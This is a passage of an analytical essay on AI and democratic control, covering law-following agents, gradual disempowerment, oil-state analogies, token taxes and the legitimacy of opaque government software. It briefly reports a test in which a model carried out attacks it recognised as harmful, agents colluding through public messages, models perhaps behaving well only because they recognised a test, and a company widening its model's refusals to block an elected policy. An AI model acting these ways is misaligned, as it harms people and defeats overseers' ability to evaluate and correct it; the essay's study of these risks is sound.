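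O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. They contrast this with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their employer more harm than good. Some customers would prefer henchmen, since a law-abiding agent will sometimes refuse to do what they want, so the proposal relies on legal requirements. It is strongest for government work, where immunity often protects officials and the state from being sued afterwards. Anyone who wanted to use an AI agent in such a role would first have to show that it follows the law.

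This would mean putting legal duties on software. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can have duties without having rights, much as a young child has rights but few duties. They also answer the old objection that we blame the stabber and not the knife. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, requiring it to do so would be reasonable.

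A harder objection is that many crimes depend on a state of mind, such as intent, which software may not have. The article disputes that AI cannot have such states, but also argues that the law could use a functional equivalent instead. A simple test is whether a person who took the same actions in the same situation would probably be breaking the law. Applying it doesn't require deciding whether the software feels anything. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for duties without full personhood in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality, but is more doubtful that developers can make compliance with the law last.

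The AISI test supports that doubt. O'Keefe and colleagues base much of their case on language models' ability to read and reason about law, and models have become far better at this since 2025. But Mythos 5 could often recognise that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out, so understanding a rule is not enough to make a model follow it.

It is also hard to verify that a model will obey. Newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations differ on why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. A licensing system that requires proof of good behaviour would face the same problem with every model.

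Even an agent that tries to follow the law needs to know what the law is. Such an agent working on Robodebt in 2015 might have refused to issue the debts if it had seen the early legal warnings about income averaging, but it would probably have issued them if it had seen only the proposal that went to cabinet, which gave no hint of a problem. Leaders who control parliament can also change the law first and give lawful orders afterwards. Training agents to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs might stop some of these cases, but neither this nor training them to follow the law helps if the people who train them are the ones plotting to take power.

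### Rival systems as a check

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems could not control all of that work. One system could then refuse a request that another had accepted, or report it.

Rival systems do not always check each other. During the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left for them. These agents had the same task and no reason to report one another. If the results of the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues also apply to government, a second supplier's model will be a poor check too when it has the same instructions and information as the first. A model that had the separate job of finding abuses and its own access to the records would probably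 do better, but it would also need somebody to report to. In the AISI test, security monitoring raised the alarm, and people then shut down every run within an hour.

### Who decides what counts as legitimate?

All these safeguards require someone to decide which orders an AI should refuse. Anthropic has set criteria for Claude in a constitution, under which the model considers whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, such as an election; whether courts, voters and the press can still hold that power to account; and whether the action is open or concealed. Most supporters of democracy would accept these criteria, but voters did not choose them and Anthropic can change them.

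Constitutional limits can also be hard to apply in time. Yoon claimed to be using a power that South Korea's constitution gives the president, and the Constitutional Court took until April to rule that he had violated the constitution. Soldiers outside the National Assembly had to decide that night whether to obey. A model in their place could reasonably refuse to take part in anything that a court could not later undo, such as arresting lawmakers before they vote, and leave judges to rule on less drastic orders. A mistaken refusal would then usually cause only a delay.

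A model's refusal to follow orders is less comforting if it extends to ordinary government. Suppose one company's model did most of the work of a tax authority, and a newly elected government wanted to raise a tax that the company disliked. The company could widen the list of orders its model refuses and so block a policy that voters had chosen. It could make every copy of the model refuse at once, unlike a soldier, who acts alone and risks punishment when refusing an order.

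A parliament could itself write and publish the list of limits for public work, and let the courts settle disputes about it. Voters could then remove the people who set the limits. But this would not stop a leader who already controlled both the parliament and the courts. A company's refusal to change its model might then be one of the few obstacles left.

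## Could citizens lose control even if every system does what it is told?

Teaching AI to refuse unlawful orders does not stop it from following lawful ones. A company might replace its accountants with software because the software costs less, a ministry might do the same with its caseworkers, and an army with its clerks and drivers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way, perhaps for good, even if nobody is plotting anything and every system follows its instructions.

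### Two reasons why institutions serve people

Their argument makes six claims.

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, taxes and compliance, so they have to look after people to some extent.
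3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less. Votes and purchases then lose some of their force too.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If all three drift away from what people want, people could become unable to influence events or command resources, and in the extreme case unable to feed themselves.

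The fourth claim already has some support, since X's feed promotes political posts that users value less than the ones they would otherwise see. But the argument depends mostly on the second claim. City bus drivers, for example, can influence the council by voting and by refusing to drive. If the buses drive themselves, the drivers can still vote, but a council that ignores them no longer risks a strike that halts the city. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

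The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He points out that the rich and powerful have always needed other people's labour and skills. If AI ended that dependence, they would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

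### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

In an invented example, a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 60 of them from taxes on wages. (In the European Union, taxes on labour bring in about half of all tax revenue.) Years later, AI does most of the work. The state still collects 100 units, but only 10 come from taxes on wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 60 | 10 |
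| Revenue from AI companies | 5 | 55 |
| Other revenue | 35 | 35 |
| Effect of a health programme that raises wages by 5% | +3 | +0.5 |
| Effect of a strike that stops a quarter of the year's wages | −15 | −2.5 |
| Effect of AI companies moving a fifth of their taxable profits abroad | −1 | −11 |

At a cost of 2 units, the health programme used to pay for itself, but it now loses 1.5 units. A general strike used to be a fiscal emergency, but it now costs about as much as the health programme. The finance minister has more to fear from an AI company that mentions moving abroad than from a general strike.

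The state may still keep the programme, because governments pay for many things that lose money when voters want them. Parties compete hard for pensioners' support, for example, even though pensioners earn few taxable wages. The state has not become poorer, and no one has lost the right to vote. The change removes only one of the state's reasons to look after citizens, so how much it matters depends on how well elections work without that reason.

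The "other revenue" in the table may also be less independent than it looks. It includes sales taxes, which people mostly pay out of their wages. If the state replaced those wages with benefits, a sales tax would only return some of the state's own money.

Kulveit and colleagues think states depend on people for three things, including taxes and force. Soldiers can refuse orders, which is a safeguard against coups, but people's reluctance also affects ordinary law enforcement, though less visibly. During Prohibition, American juries often refused to convict people who had sold alcohol, which helped make the ban unworkable. Software that detected every sale and issued every fine would have given the government less reason to reconsider the ban.

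Citizens could also lose control of the law. If AI drafts statutes, advises ministers on them and applies them to cases, the law can become too long and change too fast for anyone to follow. Citizens would then need AI to tell them what their rights were. They could still elect legislators, but the legislators would also need AI to understand the law.

### Incomes and ideas

People influence what an economy produces mainly by spending money, and most of them get that money from work. Savings might still give them some influence, because companies need finance. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which investment relies partly on workers' savings. That reliance declines once its expected future costs outweigh the savings that workers will supply. As wages approach zero under full automation, the finance available from workers' savings does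 too.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence from an absolute one. Suppose people's combined income doubles from 100 to 200 while the economy grows from 100 to 10,000, because AI-run companies mostly buy from one another. People are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 100% to 2%. Some people might happily accept this relative loss. The loss becomes absolute if people can no longer get what they need, for instance because data centres outbid farms for land and electricity.

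Their theory of culture starts from the idea that beliefs and customs spread, compete and die out somewhat as living things do. Until now they have needed human hosts, so a custom that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. This dependence on people limited how harmful a culture could become, though only weakly, since slavery and foot-binding lasted for centuries. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates, an idea could spread among them while doing serious harm to people.

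Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, gives an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users published the conversations, which were likely to end up in the training data of later models, and researchers found they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave the same way. The persona spread from one AI system to others, but only because people drew it out and found it interesting enough to share.

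Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous of the three areas because people may not notice that they have lost control of it. Unemployed people know they have lost their jobs, but people whose tastes and values have changed may simply like the new culture. This argument is very hard to test, because complaints about AI-made culture would count as evidence of a problem, and enjoyment of it could count as evidence of a worse one. The measured effects of feeds and chatbots on political opinion are also small so far, and the largest ones mostly fade.

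### Why one part of society might not rescue another

When companies misbehave today, voters can elect a government that regulates them. When a government misbehaves, newspapers can expose it and businesses can withdraw their support. Kulveit and colleagues expect these checks to weaken together. The state in the table would hesitate to regulate companies that pay more than half of its revenue. Those companies could also spend profits on lobbying. And people who get most of their news and conversation from AI might come to see leaving decisions to it as normal, or even admirable.

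The same connections could also work in people's favour. Institutions serve people tolerably well now, so voters, customers and the press could use each one to repair the others. The best reason to doubt this is competition. A company that keeps its human accountants loses business to one that replaces them, and governments worry that slowing down would help rival countries. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how competition could affect values too. A person who relies heavily on AI may come to express values that aren't their own. If such people, working with AI, still produce more than people working alone, a growing share of economic and cultural work will reflect those distorted values.

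AI that serves its user perfectly can also weaken somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) proves a simple version of this. Suppose an assistant takes 10 more actions that help its user at a bystander's expense than a reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's influence by at least 2 units. If its other actions restore at most 15 units, the bystander ends up at least 5 units worse off. The theorem doesn't show how often real assistants behave like this, but landlords' rent software is a plausible case, with the landlord as the user and the tenant as the bystander.

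### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing much work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and the usual example is a country funded by oil. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) use these states as a warning in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, and write that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens. The Saudi case is more instructive here because Saudis are fairly well off but have almost no power to remove their rulers.

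Researchers who study the political *resource curse* examine whether oil causes this lack of democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. It cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. The effect seems to have emerged only after the 1970s, and scholars still disagree about how it works.

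Most of these studies measure how much oil a country produces. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, tested the theory more directly by looking at where governments get their money. Governments that relied more on taxes, and less on oil and other non-tax revenue, were more likely to be democratic. They consistently found harm from non-tax revenue, but the benefit of higher taxes was much less clear. Oil money may therefore harm democracy more by funding patronage and repression than by freeing rulers from bargaining with taxpayers.

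Sceptics think other causes explain much of the pattern. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and found no consistent curse, though Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross found one in the same data for the years after 1980. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, which covers 100 developing countries, finds an apparent curse when it leaves out earlier democratic institutions. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, studied Guyana, where one would expect a new oil boom to damage democracy. They instead blame the country's recent troubles on its winner-take-all elections and ethnic divisions.

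Norway is the best-known counterexample. It was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it saves the revenue in a public fund that, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), plausibly benefits most citizens. Timor-Leste depends on oil far more heavily and has also built a working democracy. Evidence from Brazil suggests that the strength of institutions helps explain why countries differ. Local governments there receive offshore oil royalties almost at random, and *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) finds that the money helps incumbents win re-election where institutions are weak.

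On balance, this research suggests that a state can fund itself with unearned income without abandoning its citizens if it was already a democracy when the income began. This is encouraging for existing democracies, but discouraging for people who hope to build new ones.

But Norway's oil never replaced its nurses, teachers or police, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax on their wages. Norway has kept the dependence on people that AI might remove, so it cannot show how a democracy would fare without that dependence. AI also differs from oil in how easily a government can keep the proceeds. A government can own an oilfield, which can't move, but an AI company can threaten to leave or may be foreign to begin with. A state that lived on such companies would still have to bargain with its taxpayers, as the theory of taxation and democracy predicts, but those taxpayers would be companies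 instead of citizens.

### Votes and property do not lapse

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the main study of AI-enabled coups, agrees in his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that wages could disappear, but he denies that people as a whole would lose their economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the companies' human owners. If AI systems did earn something, people could tax it. In the example above, the 98% of the economy that people seemed to have lost would still belong to them on paper.

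Davidson accepts that a small fraction of people would own most of this wealth. He thinks power would probably become concentrated among some people, and that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely. He can't see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control when they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen to them. They are also few enough to coordinate to prevent it.

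This is a strong objection to the sixth claim, but most citizens can take little comfort from it. Democratic control fails whether power passes to software or to a few hundred shareholders and officials. People who live on shares or benefits also depend on the state in a way that workers do not, because a worker who loses all their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses the pension may have nothing. Shareholders depend on the state because property is a legal right, which is only as secure as the government that enforces it.

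People can also keep a formal power that they can no longer use. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how much it collects or what happens to the money. Voters or ministers could end up in a similar position if they approved thousands of decisions that they had no practical way to refuse. The comparison is imperfect because British kings seem to have lost their power more through revolt than through gradual, unnoticed change. Parliament's side executed one king in 1649 and another fled in 1688, which gave later monarchs good reason to cooperate.

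### An honest adviser for everyone

AI might also make citizens stronger. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. It could read every bill, explain who would gain from it and warn its user about a harmful change years ahead. Few people have ever had that kind of help. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that speak for people.

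People need more than the information a good adviser gives them. An adviser could tell the bus drivers how much bargaining power they had lost without restoring any of it. Millions of separate advisers, each serving one person, would also have to coordinate, while a company or ministry can direct all its systems toward one goal. Advisers could help people organise by finding those with shared interests and drafting agreements between them. So the objection is strongest if people use these tools while they still have votes, jobs and money to organise with.

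Davidson also points out that a slow loss of influence gives people years to notice and respond, and that later generations of AI could help them do it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving such responses out. In these scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe with little opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, instead expects conflict and mass mobilisation, possibly before the technology arrives, since people react to what they think is coming. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, he argues that people decide whether to use what an invention makes possible.

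The industrial revolution supports him up to a point. Carvalho recalls that it caused enormous upheaval, and that advanced economies then built welfare states to fend off socialist revolution. But workers won those reforms partly because factories could not run without their labor. Opposition to AI would have the same force only if it came early enough, when many of the people who would have to oppose it were still getting better off each year.

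Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to let well-aligned AI make many decisions, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He may be right that AI would make better decisions. But citizens who can no longer change a system have to rely on it to keep making good decisions, and control matters most when it stops making them.

### What the figures show so far

Nothing in current revenue figures resembles the fall from 60 to 10 in the example. The best recent estimates of where smaller changes might lead come from a model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the fact that most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital. If labour were taxed at 40% and capital at 20%, for example, the state would lose 1 unit of revenue when 5 units of income moved from wages to profits.

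In the main scenario for the EU, capital takes over another 5% of tasks in the private market and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12% and wages rise. Yet if public services expand to meet demand, the budget deficit grows by nearly 1% of total output. If governments hold services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of output. The pressure on public budgets is more than three times as great in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. It also increases if foreigners own the new capital, because part of the income is then not taxed domestically.

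Public finances could thus come under strain long before work disappears, and while most people are getting richer. That may be an opportunity, because governments would have to rethink taxes while they still needed workers.

The evidence on jobs is thin. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that people starting their careers fared worse in AI-exposed occupations while experienced workers held steady. This could be the start of a wider change or a problem confined to junior jobs. Labour's share of national income doesn't reliably show how workers are doing. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it studied, technology that lowered this share would still raise wages, provided markets were competitive.

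### Taxing AI and measuring human influence

Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a provider that billed $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies of their own would also collect it.

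The data centres that run the models would check companies' token counts to prevent under-reporting. If they couldn't verify a count, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods don't work yet, and that a company could avoid the checks by running an open model on its own machines. They also expect the United States and China to resist such a tax, and suggest that groups of countries adopt it together.

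The larger problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumption. Irwin and colleagues say that a chatbot one business sells to another would be exempt. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore seem to pay no tax on the tokens used for their work, although the proposal is mainly meant to replace lost wage taxes. Taxing business use would raise more money but also discourage useful investment.

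A tax of this kind would replace the money that wages used to bring in, but it would not make the state depend on its citizens again. The government in the table would depend on AI companies for 55 units or more. A public fund on the Norwegian model, or shares owned by individual citizens, would give people more bargaining power, because they would own part of what the state depended on. Even then, courts and elections would have to protect the fund. It would also be much easier to set up before the profits became large enough to cause a fight over who gets them.

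Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence as well, for example by tracking how much of the economy and of cultural production AI accounts for. Sahoo has worked out an index for culture, made up of four scores between 0 and 1:

- the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created
- the share of decisions about what to distribute that people made
- how much people interact with one another compared with AI
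- how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human culture

The index is a weighted average. With equal weights, scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 give an index of 0.6. Regulators would conduct a review if any one score fell sharply within a year. Assemblies of randomly chosen citizens would set the weights and limits.

Regulators could probably use such scores as an early warning, but the scores measure participation, which isn't the same as control. The second score falls when a user deliberately picks an algorithmic feed that they can leave at any time, and rises when a state broadcaster has human editors who take orders from a dictator. A better measure might record how often citizens tried to change something an institution did, and how often they succeeded.

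## Would government by an accurate but opaque system be legitimate?

Davidson's warning against keeping AI away from important decisions is strongest when lives depend on them. Suppose a health ministry divides a national budget among 150 hospitals. Its officials use a formula based on the size and age of each local population, and every year about 5,000 patients die whom a better division of the money would have saved. The ministry tests software trained on decades of hospital records. For three years the software allocates the money in a randomly chosen half of the country's regions, and avoidable deaths there fall by 8%. Across the whole country that would save 400 lives a year. But the hospital in one small town loses an eighth of its budget, and nobody can tell the town why. Although the ministry keeps nothing secret, its engineers cannot turn the software's billions of calculations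 into a reason.

Assume too that parliament chose the aim of preventing avoidable deaths, and that outside statisticians confirmed the results. The software then does what the public's representatives asked for, and does it better than the officials did. The town's residents may still have a complaint, but it can't be that the software is inaccurate.

### Results, procedures or both

Critics often call automated government illegitimate without explaining what they mean. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that these critics have mostly ignored what political philosophers have written about legitimacy. Danaher sorts those philosophers' views into three groups.

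*Pure instrumentalists* judge a public process only by its results, so they would consider the hospital software more legitimate than the officials. *Pure proceduralists* doubt that anyone can know the ideal result in advance. They judge a process by whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it, and the software fails that test however many lives it saves. On a *mixed* account, both results and procedure matter.

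Danaher favours the mixed account because each pure one has odd consequences. If only results mattered, a court could treat a witness cruelly whenever this led to a more accurate verdict. If only procedure mattered, a process that clearly led to bad decisions would be fine as long as it treated people with respect and let them take part. Danaher's argument seems right, but a mixed account provides no way to weigh lives against reasons, so it makes the hospital case a trade-off without settling it.

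### Rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher David Estlund worked out where a concern for results can lead. In Danaher's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and we ought to judge the legitimacy of procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at knowing what those outcomes are.
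3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite is in charge.

Estlund regards *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, as a threat. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to the expert who wants to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He denies that knowing better is enough to give someone authority. People must be able to accept a procedure for reasons they can understand, and experts can't always supply such reasons. Some can't put everything they know into words, and others can't explain what they know to anyone outside their field.

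Estlund was thinking of a lasting class of wiser citizens. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out that the argument also covers a group that knows better about one kind of decision, for a limited time. That version applies almost unchanged to the hospital software. The software's advantage is narrow, but a trial has measured it, and no class of supposedly wise citizens could offer such evidence.

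### Danaher's version for algorithms

Danaher uses *algocracy* as a neutral word for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He continues Estlund's numbering with an argument of his own:

5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
6. Growing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less room for people to do either.
7. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

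The argument concerns opacity, which Danaher separates from the more familiar worry that governments and companies collect people's data secretly and without consent. In 2014, for example, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customer data for up to two years, because it interfered too seriously with private life. The remedy for hidden data use is to disclose it, ask permission or stop. None of these would help the town, because the software would be just as hard to understand even if every patient had agreed to the use of their records. Robodebt had the reverse problem, since income averaging was easy to understand but the proposal to cabinet left it out.

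(Usage varies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy (2026)* treats deliberate secrecy as a second kind of opacity, alongside complexity.)

Danaher illustrates opacity with Amazon's warehouses. Shopkeepers traditionally group similar goods together, so that anyone can work out where to look. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is shelf space and records its barcode. This wastes less room, and everyone understands the purpose, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public decision-making could also move from systems that are fairly easy to follow to ones that nobody can follow.

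For Danaher, it isn't enough for the town to know that the software moves money to where it prevents the most deaths. He argues that a state that respects citizens as moral equals can't coerce them based only on a general assurance that the results are good. Citizens need to be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision, though not every detail of the calculation.

### Why neither resistance nor adaptation satisfies him

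If opaque systems threaten legitimacy, a government could refuse to use them. The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to go further and sabotage them. Danaher doubts that resistance is practical, since the technology is everywhere and people soon stop noticing it. He also thinks resistance may be wrong. In the hospital case, going back to the old formula would cause 400 more deaths a year.

Software might even improve the procedure. Officials can unknowingly favour a hospital because its manager is well connected, or distrust one because of who its patients are. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, has argued that automation can protect minorities from such hidden bias, and that some of the unease about automation may come from people who benefit from the bias. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build their own biases into the software, but he thinks it shows that opacity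 isn't the only procedural concern.

Danaher therefore considers ways to keep the software while giving people back some understanding. The town could appeal to a human panel, but the panel would have the same inputs and the same unexplained result as everyone else. A law could instead require models that people can interpret. Danaher expects companies and agencies to resist such a law, and he thinks simpler models may perform worse. If an interpretable model saved 300 lives a year instead of 400, 100 more people would die each year so that the model could be understood. Even then, most citizens and judges would need specialists to explain it to them, and the result would be rule by the knowledgeable, which Estlund objected to.

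An interpretable model may sometimes sacrifice little or no accuracy. Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) points out that many decision systems use fairly simple methods, such as decision trees, and suggests that people may overestimate the problem of opacity even for complex ones. A ministry should at least find out how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable model before it accepts an opaque one.

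Danaher's more exotic proposal is to enhance citizens with drugs or brain implants, which he had suggested in an earlier paper could help them process more information and think with less bias. He now concludes that this would mostly make people more equal to one another. Even brilliant analysts could not follow calculations with billions of components. More radical changes, such as merging minds with the software, are speculative, and he is not sure they would preserve the individual citizen, whose participation legitimacy is meant to protect.

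Personal AI assistants are more realistic, but Danaher gives a discouraging example from chess. When he wrote, teams of people and computers played the best chess, but the best human players were not necessarily the best partners because they were too inclined to overrule the machine. An assistant might likewise help the town most if the town stopped trying to understand. Danaher thinks legitimate participation requires conscious understanding of the basis for a decision. On this view, an assistant can't understand a decision on citizens' behalf, and it matters that citizens have conscious experience even though it may not matter whether the hospital software does.

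He thinks the most promising answer would combine legal review, which restricts government to systems that the ablest people can understand, with enhancement that lets everyone else catch up. He is pessimistic that the enhancement will come in time. He also leaves open whether society should accept some loss of legitimacy for better results, so his argument gives the town grounds for complaint but doesn't show that they outweigh those results.

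### Whose duty does opacity break?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity can make a government illegitimate only when the opaque government breaches its obligations to the public or violates the public's rights. For example, a minister who cuts a town's budget and refuses to explain why breaches an obligation, since ministers owe the public an account of what they do. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations. Volkov concludes that the standards philosophers have used to judge human governments apply less strongly to algorithms, and that anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs a different reason.

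If a flood closed the hospital, nobody would get reasons either, and nobody would be wronged. The software seems to fall somewhere between the minister and the flood. In List's terms, it may be an intentional agent, because it represents the hospitals and pursues a goal, but nothing suggests it is a moral agent. Parliament could give it legal duties, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose for other AI agents, but a duty to give reasons would be pointless because the software can't give any.

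The minister does have that duty, though, and keeps it after installing the software. An employer who must keep a factory safe is still responsible for its safety after buying a machine to do the inspections. The ministry also meets Lazar's condition for holding the power itself, effective control, as long as it can overrule the software or switch it off. Courts have reasoned similarly. *The contractual vacuum* describes how the District Court of The Hague found that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life, partly because it was not transparent enough. The court held the state to that standard and did not need to ask whether the software had any duties. The article also warns that when governments buy AI from outside suppliers, they keep the formal responsibility, but the suppliers hold the material they need to give reasons.

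So Volkov's premise about algorithms can be true without excusing the minister. How much the minister owes is harder to settle. A minister can give good reasons for *adopting* the software, such as the trial, the vote in parliament and the 400 lives, but the town wants a reason for its own cut. Governments do sometimes justify a procedure without justifying each result. When a popular school allocates its last places by lottery, nobody can explain why one child got in and another didn't, and most parents accept this because no child had a better claim. Unlike a lottery, the software cut the town's money because of something about the town, and the town can't tell whether that was a fair basis. Its hospital may have been wasteful, or its poorest patients may tend to die at home, where hospital records miss them.

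Volkov's argument would be stronger if nobody remained in charge. If parliament gave the software permanent control of the budget, and after some decades no one could take it back, no minister would be left to break a duty. But it would be strange if a state could escape the charge of illegitimacy by handing over power so completely that nobody was left to accuse. The legislators who handed it over would have wronged later citizens. And if the standards of legitimacy don't apply to the software, it would seem to have no right to be obeyed, just as a flood has none even though it breaks no duties.

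*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age (2026)* gives a related reason for keeping a person at the end of the chain of authorisation. It treats authorisation as a relationship between human beings, whether or not people have better judgement than the system. Having a second AI system review the hospital software would lengthen the chain, but it still wouldn't end with anyone who could answer to the town.

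### What would justify the power

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) offers a basis for the town's complaint that doesn't depend on what algorithms owe people. Lazar argues that power over other people always needs justifying, even when it is used well, because it exposes them to interference, puts them in an unequal relationship, and means they don't jointly run their own society. Good results can outweigh these objections, but removing them also requires that power be used in the right way and by those with the right to use it.

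| Lazar's standard | What it requires | The hospital software |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive justification | Power serves good ends | Met: it prevents deaths |
| Procedural legitimacy | Known limits and rules, similar treatment of similar cases, a real chance to challenge decisions | Partly met: the town can appeal but has no reasons to dispute |
| Proper authority | Those who hold the power have the community's authorisation | Met while parliament can withdraw its approval |

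Lazar adds a *publicity requirement*: reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the other standards are met. In his example, a town decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only those chosen, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. The stranger may be a constable, but you have no way of knowing. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

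This requirement is less demanding than it sounds. Lazar thinks officials owe explanations to the person a decision affects, but mainly to the political community. They don't have to explain every decision as it happens if they can do so when asked, and sometimes explaining the system as a whole is enough. Citizens need to know what rules and data the system uses, who authorised it, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, but they don't need to know how the model works internally. The ministry could test some of this without understanding the software, for instance by entering data for two hospitals that differ in only one respect. But the ministry would fall short of Lazar's further demand for evidence that the software reaches the right decisions for the right reasons.

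One objection is that most patients would choose a more effective drug over one whose workings doctors can explain. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator. He also thinks the drug is a special case, because researchers can test it in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend are much harder to check, because nobody can observe what a defendant held in jail would have done if released.

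The hospital software is more like the drug than most government software is, because the ministry tested it in a randomised trial. But the town and the ministry have slightly different goals. The ministry wants the fewest deaths in the country, and it might achieve that by closing the town's maternity ward. Another difference is that a patient can refuse the drug.

Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree and allows that a sufficiently good end can outweigh the objections to power, if less objectionable means would not achieve something comparable. Saving four hundred lives a year may well be a good enough end. If so, the ministry could use the software, but it should keep looking for a version it can explain. It should also make sure that parliament can withdraw its approval in practice. After ten years, the officials who knew how to divide the budget may have retired, leaving nobody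 to do it if parliament voted to switch the software off. Keeping a small team trained to do it would be expensive, but without one the yearly vote could become a formality.

### Citizens already defer to experts

Few people in the town could have explained the ministry's old formula either. Sorota argues in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that modern democracies already run on a "paradigm of deference", in which citizens vote every few years and leave daily decisions to officials. This alarms him because he thinks it has prepared people to let AI decide for them. Someone who likes the hospital software could draw the opposite conclusion and ask why it is acceptable to defer to an economist in the ministry but not to the software.

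Danaher answers that deference to experts is a compromise, not something to cherish, and that data-mining may widen the gap between those who understand a decision and those who must live with it. Deferring to experts also differs from deferring to an opaque system, because outsiders can often examine the experts' reasoning. A central bank's interest-rate committee is very remote from voters, but many such committees publish their reasoning, and economists outside the bank criticize it. Even voters who can't follow the argument can see that it is taking place. A local newspaper could ask a health economist whether the old hospital formula had treated the town fairly, but it has no one to ask about the software.

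However, explanation doesn't remove the dependence on experts. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that common ways of explaining algorithms create new dependence on experts, and that explanations should instead help the public scrutinise how officials use their power.

Opacity also makes a mistake hard to tell from a clever decision. Sorota recalls Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which four great computers run the world economy. They seem to make costly errors, but the errors turn out to be deliberate and to hurt people plotting against the computers. In the story this is good news. If the town's cut looked like a mistake, the ministry could wait for the national death figures, but these might keep improving even if the cut was a mistake.

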